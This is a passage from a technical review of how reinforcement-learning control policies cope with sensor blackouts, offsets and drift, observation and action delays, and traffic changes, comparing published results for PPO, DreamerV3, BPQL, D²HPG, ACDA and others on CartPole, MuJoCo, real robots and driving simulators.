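The proof assumes that readings are bounded, that both $L_\pi$ and $L_Q$ are finite, and that the robot and its sensors settle into stable long-run behaviour. It also assumes that failures are unrelated to what the robot is doing. A hard landing that shakes a connector loose would violate that assumption, and sensors may well fail at such moments. The bound applies only to a policy that acts only on its current observation, so it does not explain the Transformer's better results.

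Some sensors fail permanently. Memory then becomes less useful as the last good reading ages, and the policy has to rely on the other sensors. Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, note that robot sensors wear out over time, and they use masking during training to prepare policies for the loss.

### Navigating through a blackout

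Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, tested longer outages. A simulated robot had 50 steps to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre maze. In some tests, the camera image turned black when the robot entered a square zone of the maze and stayed black until it left.

The benchmark compares PPO, PPO with an LSTM, TD3 (an algorithm that learns from stored experience) and DreamerV3. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next, and trains its policy on those predictions. Its world model also has a recurrent memory. The table gives success rates with and without a zone of 3 by 3 metres:

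| Algorithm | Trained without zone, tested without | Trained without, tested with | Trained with zone, tested without | Trained with, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 90.8% | 73.2% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
| TD3 | 88.8% | 68.4% | 82.4% | 73.2% |
| PPO with LSTM | 82.2% | plotted only | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| PPO | 71.6% | plotted only | 71.0% | 69.2% |

Training with blackouts lowered scores in the nominal condition by 4.4 percentage points for DreamerV3, 6.4 for TD3 and 9.8 for PPO with an LSTM. Standard PPO lost only 0.6 points, but it had started from the lowest score. The repeated tests measured only variation between evaluation runs, so small differences could still be due to chance in a single training run.

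DreamerV3 did best in every condition. After training with blackouts, it beat TD3, which has no memory, by 7.4 points in a maze with a blackout zone. Its lead was 2.0 points when both agents trained and tested without a blackout zone. This is modest evidence that DreamerV3's memory or its predictions helped. But PPO with an LSTM did worse in blackouts than PPO without one. With lidar, a laser distance sensor, the LSTM version failed to learn at any learning rate tried. Rodić's recurrent PPO was similarly weak on CartPole, scoring far below standard PPO even without noise.

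The effect of training was clearer in an easier test, in which Wisniewski and colleagues removed the obstacles and placed the blackout zone around the goal. Policies trained without blackouts nearly always failed, including the two with memory, although the robot could have seen the goal before the camera went dark. PPO typically stopped moving once inside the zone. After training with blackouts, DreamerV3 reached the goal in 87 of 100 runs and standard PPO in 71. Standard PPO has no memory, and its recorded paths show that it drove in circles until it ran into the goal, so success in a blackout doesn't prove that a policy remembers anything.

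In the lidar tests, which added errors of up to 5 metres inside the zone, training PPO with a 3-by-3 zone lowered its success rate in a clean maze from 83% to 68%, but raised it from 35% to 54% in a maze with a 7-by-7 zone. It also increased crashes. In 100 plotted runs with the larger zone, the policy trained without noise succeeded 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times, while the policy trained with noise succeeded 49 times and crashed 51 times.

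The reward encourages this gamble. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a crash and −0.02 for every other step, so standing still for all 50 steps returns −1. A drive that ends at the tenth step returns 0.82 if it reaches the goal and −1.18 if it crashes. Driving blind therefore has a higher expected return than standing still whenever the chance of success is above 9%. The researchers call the resulting behaviour unacceptable for safety-critical uses.

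### Longer gaps and newer world models

Later results also favour world models, though the baseline is not always PPO. In *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), a preprint on exploration by ground vehicles, hiding 20% of the lidar beams reduced a world-model agent's performance by 15%, compared with 32% for SAC and 41% for TD3. Masking part of each scan is a milder fault than a blackout, because the remaining beams still cover much of the surroundings.

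Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, tested complete sensor outages on a real quadrotor. They used a DreamerV3-style model and withheld state and depth readings for 5 seconds at a time, so the policy acted on predicted readings instead. The drone covered 76% of a 24.7-metre flight during these outages. The predictions became less accurate over each outage and recovered when the sensor readings returned.

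How long memory can stand in for missing sensor readings depends on how fast the machine's dynamics amplify small errors. If a vehicle misjudges a steady velocity by 0.1 metres per second, its position estimate is off by half a metre after 5 seconds. Errors grow much faster in CartPole because a falling pole accelerates. Near upright, with the usual constants, an error of 0.01 radians in the last known angle grows to about 0.27 radians within one second, even if the policy predicts the effect of every push perfectly. That exceeds the 0.21-radian lean at which the episode ends.

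### Which offsets a policy can find

An offset is harder to detect than a blackout because the readings still look normal. Sometimes, though, the offset makes the readings physically inconsistent with each other. Suppose CartPole's angle sensor reads 0.05 radians when the pole is upright and still. If the pole were really leaning by 0.05 radians, its angular velocity would change by about 0.16 radians per second over ten steps without a push. If the velocity sensor shows no such change, the angle reading must be wrong, and a policy that remembers its pushes and readings could in principle learn to correct it.

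An offset in the cart's *position* leaves no such trace. The cart and pole move in the same way anywhere on the track, so a cart at 0.5 with an accurate sensor produces the same readings as a cart at 0 with an offset of 0.5. Even a policy that remembers every past reading cannot distinguish the two until the cart reaches the end of the track. The policy can only keep a wider margin from the ends of the track or use another source of information about the cart's position.

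When a sensor drifts slowly, a correction also goes out of date. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulates a gradual change in the relation between the true state and the sensor readings. A controller that kept using its original sensor model had a persistent tracking error. One designed to tolerate disturbances stayed within its limits but could not correct the bias either. The paper's proposed controller, which updates its model when its prediction errors rise, did correct the bias. None of these controllers is a PPO policy, but a policy frozen after training faces the same difficulty unless it has learned to adjust through its memory.

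A second sensor can reveal errors that are undetectable from one sensor's history. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, compare a world model's predictions with its inferences from each combination of sensors, and ignore the sensors that cause the largest mismatch. This preserved more of DreamerV3's performance in simulated driving as up to five sensors failed, but at least one sensor was always working. The method also relies on faults producing a noticeable mismatch. A sensor that drifts slowly enough could stay close to the model's predictions at every step while its total error grows.

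## Action and observation delay

A delayed sensor correctly reports a past state, unlike a drifting sensor, which misreports the current one. A policy that treats the delayed reading as current may, for example, correct a robot's lean after the lean is gone. If the delay is fixed and known, the agent can in principle compensate by keeping a list of its recent actions. In practice, the list makes learning harder and doesn't record random events that happened during the delay.

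### The augmented state

Suppose CartPole's readings arrive three steps late. At step $t$ the policy receives $s_{t-3}$, but it has pushed the cart three times since then. The pole's current position depends on whether those pushes went left or right, so the reading alone no longer determines the probabilities of what happens next. The task has lost the Markov property, although the physics is unchanged.

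Adding the missing pushes restores it. For a delay of $\Delta$ steps, Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, build the augmented state from $s_{t-\Delta}$ and the $\Delta$ actions that the agent has sent since. In the three-step example it is

$$x_t = (s_{t-3},\; a_{t-3},\; a_{t-2},\; a_{t-1})$$

When the agent sends a new action, the list gains that action and drops its oldest one, and the next observation, $s_{t-\Delta+1}$, replaces the old state. The distribution of $s_{t-\Delta+1}$ depends only on $s_{t-\Delta}$ and $a_{t-\Delta}$, both of which are in $x_t$. The delayed task is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state, and PPO or any other standard algorithm can be trained on it without modification.

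The agent still doesn't see the current state, but $x_t$ fixes the probability of each possible one. Researchers call this distribution the *belief*. With a delay of two steps it is

$$b(s_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{s_{t-1}} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, P(s_{t-1} \mid s_{t-2}, a_{t-2})$$

Action delay leads to the same problem as observation delay. The agent sees the current state immediately, but its $\Delta$ earlier commands are still waiting in the queue. With either kind of delay, the agent knows one exact state and the $\Delta$ actions that follow it, and its new action takes effect after the last of them. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) therefore combines the time for observing, computing and acting into a single delay.

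This equivalence depends on when rewards arrive. If rewards arrive on time but observations arrive late, a reward can reveal information about the current state, so Lee and colleagues assume that the two arrive together. The equivalence also fails when delays vary. A timestamp shows how old an observation is, but when the agent sends a command, it cannot know how long that command will take to have an effect.

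With a delay of $\Delta$ steps, the number of possible augmented states is $|\mathcal S| \times |\mathcal A|^{\Delta}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. CartPole has two actions, so each old state can be paired with 8 different sequences of pushes at a delay of three steps, 1,024 at ten and about a million at twenty. The input to a neural network grows more slowly, because each pending action adds only a few numbers. HalfCheetah has 17 observed variables and six motors, so the input has 137 numbers at a delay of 20 steps. The network still has to learn how all the possible combinations affect the robot.

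### How far a pole falls during a delay

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the machine changes. For CartPole, the equation of motion given earlier answers this. Near upright, $\sin\theta \approx \theta$ and $\cos\theta \approx 1$, and without a push the equation becomes

$$\ddot\theta = \lambda^2\theta, \qquad \lambda^2 = \frac{g}{l\left(\tfrac{4}{3}-\tfrac{m}{M}\right)} = \frac{9.8}{0.5 \times 1.242} \approx 15.8$$

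so $\lambda$ is about 4 per second. The pole's motion is a mix of a part that dies away and a part that grows. The growing part, $\theta + \dot\theta/\lambda$, increases by a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$ over a time $t$, so it doubles every $\ln 2/\lambda \approx 0.17$ seconds, or nearly nine control steps.

| Delay | Time | Growth of an uncorrected tilt | Lean after that many pushes in one direction |
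|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 20 ms | × 1.08 | 0° (the angle changes one step later) |
| 3 steps | 60 ms | × 1.27 | 1.0° |
| 10 steps | 200 ms | × 2.21 | past the 12° limit |

The last column, which starts from an upright, motionless pole, shows that repeated pushes in one direction are a bigger problem than gravity. A tilt of 2 degrees grows to only 4.4 degrees in ten steps, which leaves time for a correction. But nine pushes in the same direction are enough to end the episode, so a queue of ten actions can make the pole fall before any new action takes effect. A policy without memory is prone to fill the queue with such pushes, because it keeps correcting a lean for as long as its old readings show one.

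A controller that sets each push by multiplying the latest angle and angular velocity by fixed gains cannot keep the pole upright if the delay is too long. Standard stability analysis puts the limit at $\sqrt{2}/\lambda$, which is 0.36 seconds or about 18 steps, whatever the gains. CartPole's short track and fixed-size pushes probably lower the limit for a real policy. An agent that keeps track of the queued pushes can handle longer delays because it can predict where the pole will be.

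Converting steps to milliseconds also shows how different "a delay of ten steps" can be:

| Environment | One step | Ten steps | Steps in 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 20 ms | 0.2 s | 5 |
| Hopper | 8 ms | 0.08 s | 12.5 |
| Unitree G1 | 20 ms | 0.2 s | 5 |
| Highway-env | 1,000 ms | 10 s | 0.1 |

A ten-step delay would be a third of a Highway-env episode. Step length can differ even between simulated robots with the same name. A HalfCheetah step lasts 50 milliseconds in Gymnasium, the usual library of test environments, but 4.12 milliseconds in the version of the PyBullet simulator used in *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays* (Sandha, Garcia and colleagues, 2020).

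### Learning with a list of pending actions

Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) ran an early deep-learning test of the augmented state in *At Human Speed*. They wanted game-playing agents to react no faster than people, so they delayed every action by up to five steps, or 333 milliseconds, and gave the agent the full queue of delayed actions. Scores still fell significantly as the delay grew on five of six Atari games, and results on the sixth, Ms. Pacman, were mixed.

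Lee and colleagues measured how much performance agents lose to delay on simulated robots. They built every agent on soft actor-critic (SAC) and trained it for a million steps, with five seeds, at a fixed delay of 5, 10 or 20 steps. The table gives the agents' mean returns at the three delays, in that order. "Inverted pendulum" is a cart-pole task in MuJoCo.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Inverted pendulum |
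|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no delay | 8,608 | 2,435 | 964 |
| SAC, ignoring the delay | −276 / −281 / −262 | 89 / 40 / 28 | 32 / 21 / 24 |
| SAC with augmented state | 2,131 / 946 / 111 | 2,231 / 1,003 / 299 | 936 / 932 / 341 |
| BPQL | 5,216 / 4,267 / 2,861 | 2,136 / 2,045 / 1,527 | 946 / 920 / 568 |
| D²HPG | 5,226 / 4,551 / 4,089 | 2,510 / 2,375 / 1,819 | 950 / 937 / 637 |

Agents that ignored the delay learned almost nothing, even when trained with it. On the pendulum, adding the list of pending actions to the input nearly solved the problem for delays of up to ten steps. On HalfCheetah, which has six motors compared with the pendulum's one, the same change recovered only a quarter of the undelayed score at a delay of five steps and almost none at twenty.

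These returns are averaged over all of training. That is a reasonable way to measure how much a larger state hinders learning, but it understates how well the final policies perform.

BPQL (belief projection-based Q-learning) reduces the burden of the augmented state by using it only as input to the policy. The critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, evaluates actions in ordinary undelayed states. This is possible because delayed observations eventually arrive, and the training data can then pair each action with the state in which it took effect.

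Lee and colleagues' algorithm, D²HPG, uses the fact that many augmented states are interchangeable. For example, an old pole position followed by a left push and then a right push can lead to the same current pole state as a slightly different position followed by the same pushes in reverse order, and the best next push is then the same. Their theory merges all augmented states that produce the same belief about the current state. If the physics is deterministic, each belief is a single certain state, so merging leaves no more states than the original task had. Their bound on how much data the agent needs then no longer depends on the delay.

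Finding these groups directly would take a lot of data, so the practical version of D²HPG skips the search. It realigns the training records as BPQL does, trains an undelayed policy on them, and trains the delayed policy to match that policy's actions. The delayed policy also learns through BPQL, so D²HPG adds the undelayed policy's guidance to an existing algorithm. On HalfCheetah, this addition made little difference with a five-step delay but raised the return by 43% with a twenty-step delay.

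Another approach is to predict the current state explicitly. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), Derman, Dalal and Mannor train an agent as if there were no delay, together with a model that predicts one step ahead. At run time, the agent applies the model once for each pending action and responds to the predicted state. Because the delay enters only at this stage, an agent trained with a 10-step delay could run with delays of 5 to 15 steps, and it did better at the shorter delays. However, each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, a SAC version of this method scored 926 on the pendulum with a 5-step delay, 714 with 10 steps and 68 with 20.

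### Why randomness changes the result

Merging and prediction both work best when the physics is deterministic. An agent can then start from the last observation, apply the listed actions in order, and compute the exact current state. With a perfect model, delay would not reduce its performance, except perhaps in the opening steps before the first observation arrives.

Wikman and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a fair coin. At each step, the agent earns a reward of 1 if it names the side facing up, and then the coin is flipped again. Without delay, it earns 1 every time. With a one-step delay, it has to guess the result of a flip it has not seen, so it earns 0.5 on average, however good its algorithm or memory.

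To see how this plays out on a robot, they trained BPQL on HalfCheetah at eight delays, with random noise added to the motor commands. They express the noise as a share of the full command range, which runs from −1 to 1, so 5% means a standard deviation of 0.10. The table shows a selection of their results:

| Action noise | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps | 15 steps | 21 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
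| None | 8,159 | 6,027 | 5,778 | 5,862 | 5,774 | 3,903 |
| 5% | 7,121 | 5,400 | 5,011 | 4,993 | 4,779 | 4,517 |
| 10% | 6,459 | 4,377 | 3,544 | 3,721 | 2,518 | 3,641 |
| 20% | 4,929 | 3,192 | 2,903 | 1,907 | 1,776 | 1,301 |

Without noise, the return dropped by a quarter between three and six steps of delay, then hardly changed up to 21 steps. With 20% noise, it fell another 44% between six and 21 steps. The contrast is less clear than the paper's summary suggests, because the curve at 5% noise is also nearly flat after nine steps, and the noise-free agent did worse than the 5% agent at 24 steps.

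Performance drops more abruptly for Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. Without noise, it scored between 5,200 and 5,500 at every delay up to 18 steps. With 2.5% noise, it scored just as well up to 15 steps, but only 1,692 at 18 and 740 at 24. The noise apparently made the robot fall at long delays, though it made no visible difference at short ones.

Individual cells may be unreliable because each appears to come from one trained policy, and the score is the best of about a hundred evaluations during training, with ten episodes in each. Wikman and colleagues attribute some odd results elsewhere in the study to chance. However, the broad pattern for HalfCheetah at 20% noise is much larger than the irregularities.

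The choice of the best evaluation also helps to explain a disagreement with Lee and colleagues, whose figures average over the whole of training. In their noise-free table, BPQL's HalfCheetah return falls from 5,216 at a delay of five steps to 2,861 at twenty, with no plateau. Long delays probably make learning much slower in deterministic physics, even where the best policy found is hardly worse. Slower learning would also account for the early drop in the noise-free row, since an agent with perfect knowledge of the physics should show no drop at all.

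Why the loss keeps growing with noise depends on what the machine does with each random disturbance. In the coin task, a second step of delay costs nothing extra, because one flip has no effect on the next. A pole amplifies every jolt. Suppose a small random kick changes the pole's angular velocity at each step of length $\tau$. After a delay of $\Delta$ steps, the part of the tilt that no agent could have predicted has a standard deviation proportional to

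$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta-1} e^{2\lambda i \tau}}$$

On CartPole, the typical error that random disturbances build up during a delay is 1.9 times the one-step value after three steps and 4.8 times after ten. If the pole didn't amplify the disturbances, the ten-step figure would be only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. In an unstable system, random errors accumulate during the delay, and the early ones grow before the controller can correct them.

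D²HPG, whose shortcut is exact only in deterministic physics, is another example of the same effect. At a delay of ten steps, Lee and colleagues added command noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, which on HalfCheetah is as strong as Wikman's 5%. D²HPG kept 65% of its noise-free return on HalfCheetah, compared with 75% for BPQL, and 68% on Hopper, compared with 84%. Multiplying these shares by the returns in the earlier table puts BPQL ahead by about 3,200 to 2,960 on HalfCheetah and 1,720 to 1,610 on Hopper. By the same calculation, BPQL leads very narrowly on Humanoid, while D²HPG stays ahead on Ant and Walker2d. D²HPG's advantage at ten steps thus disappears on three of the five tasks, though it might survive at twenty, where Lee and colleagues did not add noise.

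The standard MuJoCo tasks are deterministic once an episode has begun. If an agent uses its pending actions, a flat delay curve on such a task mainly shows that the agent has learned to predict the simulator. The curve is likely to overstate how well the agent would handle delay on a real robot, whose feet slip and whose motors respond unevenly. Wikman and colleagues conclude that fair tests of delay need random dynamics, and their grid is a good model because it varies both the delay and the randomness. Standard PPO has no record of its pending actions, so it can't predict their effects even when the physics is deterministic.

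### Delays that vary

On a network, delay changes from one message to the next. Wikman and colleagues sent 100,000 packets over a university library's WiFi at lunchtime, one every 8 milliseconds. The median round trip took one 8-millisecond period and the average took 2.8 periods, but 1% took more than 16 periods and the slowest took 49. The usual remedy is to hold every command until a fixed worst-case delay has passed. This makes the delay constant, so methods like BPQL can be used, but the agent always acts on old information even though most messages arrive promptly.

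ACDA (actor-critic with delay adaptation) sends the robot a table of actions instead of a single action. Each row holds the actions to use if the message arrives after a given number of steps, and a small program on the robot picks the row that matches the actual delay. To fill in a row, the agent guesses which earlier commands the robot will have carried out by then, assuming that those commands had the same delay as the row. The guess is good when delays change slowly, as they did in the WiFi recordings.

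With the library delays and 5% action noise, ACDA returned 8,369 on HalfCheetah. BPQL, which held every command for 16 steps, returned 3,209, slightly less than the 3,325 from a SAC agent that ignored the delay. Holding commands for the worst-case delay can therefore lower the return as much as ignoring the delay. The test exaggerates the delays because it replays the recordings in control steps, and a HalfCheetah step is about six times as long as the 8 milliseconds between packets.

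ACDA came first in 24 of 25 combinations of task and delay pattern when its rivals assumed the worst-case delay, and in 15 when each rival assumed the delay that suited it best. Its advantage grew with noise. Under a pattern that alternates between delays of one or two steps and bursts of 22- to 24-step delays, raising the action noise from zero to 20% cut ACDA's HalfCheetah return by 27% and BPQL's by 55%. This fits the earlier explanation that more noise makes recent information more valuable and that ACDA uses this information when it is available.

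When delays vary, observations can also arrive out of order. This is harmless if each observation shows the full state, because the agent can use the newest and discard the rest. But a camera image may show only part of the state, so an older image that arrives late may still show something the newer one doesn't.

Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, adapted DreamerV3 to this problem. Their agent, DA-Dreamer, stores its memory from just before the earliest missing observation. When a late observation arrives, the agent goes back to that point and works forward to the present, using the world model's predictions wherever observations are still missing. The world model trains on complete, correctly ordered recordings, since all observations have arrived by the end of an episode.

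The table compares it with Stack-Dreamer, which feeds whatever observations have arrived into an ordinary DreamerV3, and with Encoding, an earlier method for tasks with full observations. Delays varied at random between 0 and 10 steps (first figure) or 0 and 20 steps (second figure), and all agents trained with these delays.

| Task | DA-Dreamer | Stack-Dreamer | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,985 / 2,959 | 1,960 / 1,045 | 4,189 / 4,243 |
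| Hopper | 2,251 / 1,714 | 2,694 / 2,982 | 2,374 / 1,707 |
| Humanoid | 1,854 / 856 | 522 / 418 | 552 / 546 |
| Swimmer | 347 / 350 | 347 / 348 | 122 / 118 |

DA-Dreamer was far ahead on Humanoid, which has the largest observations of the four. Stack-Dreamer won on Hopper and Encoding won on HalfCheetah at the longer delays, so the claim that DA-Dreamer consistently outperforms the other methods is too strong. Its clearest success was with camera images. On robot-arm tasks with only 50 steps per episode and delays of about 20 steps, DA-Dreamer reached a target in every episode and pressed a button behind a wall in 91% of episodes. An agent that treated the latest image as current succeeded in 25% and 12%, respectively. With delays of 0 to 5 steps, this simpler agent did as well as DA-Dreamer or slightly better on both tasks.

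Karamzade and colleagues also added noise to HalfCheetah's commands, with delays of 0 to 10 steps. Their weakest noise has a variance of 0.2 (a standard deviation of about 0.45), which is more than the strongest noise in Wikman's HalfCheetah grid. At that level, DA-Dreamer's return fell from 4,985 to 3,400 and Encoding's from 4,189 to 3,539. At a variance of 1, which is enough to overwhelm the policy's commands, they scored 588 and 384. HalfCheetah would run badly with such noisy motors even if observations were instant, and the noise tests cover only one range of delays, so they show how each method copes with both disturbances but not how much the delay worsened the effect of the noise.

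### From the simulator to a real car

Sandha and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with PPO on a physical machine, DeepRacer, a self-driving model car at 1/18 scale. They observed that delay on a robot depends on ordinary conditions, such as whether the processor is busy with another program. The policy network took 15 to 20 milliseconds to run on the GPU and up to 34 milliseconds on the CPU. The time between camera images varied from 20 to 45 milliseconds.

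Sandha and colleagues trained two kinds of PPO policy in simulation, both with delays that varied from 10 to 120 milliseconds. One kind saw only the camera image. The other also received the measured delay and the time between images as two extra inputs. These are the numbers of laps that the policies completed on a real track, out of 24 attempts at each delay:

| Delay | Policy with measured delay | Policy without it |
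|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 | 20 |
| 60 ms | 17 | 11 |
| 100 ms | 13 | 7 |

Neither gap of six laps is statistically conclusive by itself, but the same method also did better in simulated tests on the car, HalfCheetah and Ant. The policy with information about the delay also slowed from 1.50 to 1.40 metres per second as the delay grew, mostly in curves. The other stayed at about 1.45, because a policy trained with many delays but without information about which one applies has to compromise. At 1.45 metres per second, the car travels 14.5 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, more than a quarter of the track's width.

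### PPO policies that trained without delay

Nearly all of these agents were trained with the same delay they were tested with. There is little evidence on the more basic question of how a standard PPO policy performs when a delay is added only after training. Published curves that vary only the delay and report PPO's returns as numbers are hard to find.

In an appendix, Sandha and colleagues report training three feed-forward PPO policies on PyBullet's HalfCheetah without delay and then testing them with delays of up to about 41 milliseconds. The policies failed at delays of 8.24 milliseconds (two simulator steps) and above. Three recurrent policies scored higher without delay but failed at the same point, so memory did not help policies that had never needed it to handle delay. The test is seriously flawed as a measure of delay because, beyond one step, the time between observations grew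 with the delay. At 8.24 milliseconds, the policy acted late and half as often as in training, and either change could have caused the failure. The results appear only in a plot.

Some other PPO tests come close to measuring how a policy trained without delay performs under delay. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) tested an agent called HR3L and a PPO agent on simulated robots controlled over a link with delays of 10, 20 or 30 milliseconds. Relative to their own performance with ideal communication, the two agents lost similar amounts at 10 milliseconds, but PPO lost twice as much as HR3L at 20 and 30. Both trained in the same environment, which makes the comparison fair but does not by itself show that PPO trained without delay. The Hopper benchmark described earlier only tests delays of up to two steps.

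Results for other policies suggest that the losses are large. Karamzade and colleagues trained DA-Dreamer without delay and then ran it with random delays of 0 to 10 steps. Its return on HalfCheetah was 2,642, about half that of the version trained with delay, even though it could still replay late observations through its world model, which standard PPO cannot do. Sandha and colleagues cite an earlier robot-arm experiment in which leaving random delays out of training cut success on the real machine from 89% to 29%.

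In *Homeward* (2026), success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when robot-arm policies trained by other methods received observations that were 0.25 seconds old, a delay of five control steps. These policies plan several movements at a time, so a plan based on an old position made the arm repeat movements it had already finished. When the controller instead held the arm still until each plan was ready, a version that also corrected for camera changes lost at most 3.7 points in the same kinds of task. Pausing does little harm when an arm works above a table, but it would not work for balancing a pole, which would keep falling during the pause.

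The missing PPO experiment would take little compute. It needs several CartPole policies that score 500 without delay, and a queue that delays their pushes by zero to ten steps while they continue to act every 20 milliseconds. A second run with small random kicks to the pole would show how much of the loss comes from the delay alone. Retraining the same policies with the queued pushes added to their observations would show how much of the loss this augmented state can recover.

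## Noise and delay in other driving tests

Highway-env gives the policy a list of vehicle positions once a second, and a built-in controller does the steering. In four other simulators, the policy works from images or distance readings and steers the car itself.

| Simulator | Observation | Action | Control rate | Other traffic | Noise or delay tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | 96 × 96-pixel image from above | steering, gas, brake | 50 per second | none | nearest test: noise in Gran Turismo |
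| Duckietown | usually the robot's front camera | speed and steering | not stated in the delay test | none described in the delay test | action delays of 0.01 to 1 second |
| MetaDrive | distances up to 50 metres, route, own speed and heading | steering, acceleration | 10 per second by default | cars, sometimes pedestrians | Gaussian noise on the distances |
| CARLA | cameras, lidar or a view from above | steering, throttle, brake | adjustable, often 10 or 20 per second | cars and pedestrians | failing sensors, command delays up to 1 second |

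Inputs can differ even within one simulator. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes MetaDrive's standard setup as measuring distances in 240 directions around the car. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) instead uses a camera image and a few state variables, so a noise level of 0.1 would mean something different in each setup.

### Traffic changes in two Delft theses

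Like Rodić's thesis, two other Delft bachelor theses from June 2025 tested robustness on Highway-env. They changed the road and the traffic but added no noise to the policy's sensor readings.

*Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation* (Toadere, 2025) compared DQN with QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. It also tested two cautious variants of QR-DQN that choose actions by the lowest 10% or 40% of that range. All four agents trained for 50,000 steps on three lanes with 50 other cars. Toadere then changed one condition at a time and ran 1,000 episodes for each of five seeds. The table gives the mean return and the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

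| Agent | Training road (3 lanes) | 4 lanes | 6 lanes | Aggressive drivers | Density setting raised 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 30.4 / 20.4% | 30.0 / 20.8% | 29.3 / 20.8% | 29.1 / 24.5% | 17.1 / 81.4% |
| QR-DQN | 31.2 / 15.4% | 32.6 / 5.2% | 32.3 / 5.6% | 28.3 / 25.0% | 15.6 / 86.8% |
| Lowest 10% | 31.4 / 5.7% | 31.7 / 4.4% | 31.1 / 6.6% | 29.6 / 13.0% | 15.5 / 84.6% |
| Lowest 40% | 31.7 / 8.7% | 32.4 / 2.7% | 32.1 / 2.6% | 28.8 / 20.1% | 16.1 / 83.9% |

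Adding a fourth lane cut QR-DQN's collision rate by two thirds, probably because the car had more room. Sensor noise removes information, so it rarely helps a policy that already drives well. Changing the road can make the task easier or harder, so a plot of performance against the number of lanes is not a degradation curve in the usual sense.

Agents with similar returns also differed widely in safety. On the training road, DQN crashed more than three times as often as the most cautious variant, but its return was only 3% lower. Toadere attributes this to Highway-env's reward function, which still gives a high return to a drive that ends in a late crash. Rodić's returns for PPO under noise come from the same simulator, so they may also hide differences in safety.

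In *Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain*, Polovina (2025) tested SAC, an algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. An entropy coefficient sets the size of that reward. The agents trained on a four-lane road with 20 other cars, choosing an action five times a second for up to 40 seconds. The first test changed only the number of other cars, to 10, 30, 70 or 130. The second also cut the road to two lanes and made the other drivers aggressive. The published settings list observation noise as 0.0.

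| Entropy coefficient | First test: return | First test: crashes | Second test: return | Second test: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99–112 | 12–22% | 85–95 | 64–71% |
| 0.05 | 123–136 | 2–4% | 116–120 | 4–16% |
| 0.2 | 128–134 | 0–2% | 117–121 | 10–16% |
| 0.9 | 139–143 | 0% | 135–139 | 0–4% |
| Tuned automatically | 143–152 | 0–2% | 142–148 | 0–3% |

Polovina describes the 0.001 agent's crash rate in the first test as "zero or near-zero", but the thesis's table contradicts this. The ranking of the other agents is clearer. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, an earlier Delft thesis on SAC in CARLA, Ortal (2023) also found that agents trained with more entropy adapted better to unfamiliar environments but did worse in the familiar one.

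The number of cars had surprisingly little effect in the first test, probably because of how Highway-env places them. Each new car starts roughly 20 metres beyond the last, so adding cars makes the column of traffic longer but not denser. A column of 130 cars is about 2.6 kilometres long. At its maximum speed of 40 metres per second, the policy's car covers only 1.6 kilometres in 40 seconds, so it never reaches the far end. Toadere changed the density setting, which does bring the cars closer together, and more than 80% of episodes ended in a collision.

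Polovina also averaged the actions of five separately trained networks at every step, so the crash rates are for the five networks combined. A single network might do worse.

### Collision rates under sensor noise

Few studies report collisions at several noise levels. *REINS* (2026) does so, with relative noise, for two trajectory planners on a simulated highway where the surrounding cars react to the planner's car. In a separate test, 5% of frames went missing. These are the collision rates:

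| Condition | REINS | Plan-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5.67% | 12.83% |
| 2.5% noise | 5.92% | 13.71% |
| 5% noise | 6.51% | 15.42% |
| 10% noise | 8.14% | 19.87% |
| 5% of frames dropped | 6.88% | 16.50% |

At 10% noise, collisions rose by 44% for REINS and by 55% for Plan-R1. Neither planner is standard PPO, and REINS checks each action by simulating several steps ahead before taking it. The table is still useful because its noise probably starts at a much milder level than in Rodić's tests.

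In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) replayed recorded Waymo traffic in the MetaDrive simulator and added Gaussian noise to the policy's 120 distance readings. The readings run from 0 to 1 over 50 metres, so a noise level of 0.01 is an error of half a metre and 0.1 is 5 metres. They tested five algorithms that maximize reward while limiting a safety cost, including PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that penalizes unsafe behaviour more heavily when the safety cost exceeds a limit. Each time step with a collision adds 2 to the cost, and so does each step off the road.

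Constrained policy optimization (CPO), another of the five, had a cost of about 2 without noise and over 10 at fairly low noise levels. When CPO also received a prediction of how soon the next violation would come, its cost stayed below 3 at every noise level. The cost combines crashes with road departures, so it is not a collision rate. PPO-Lagrangian's results under noise appear only in a plot.

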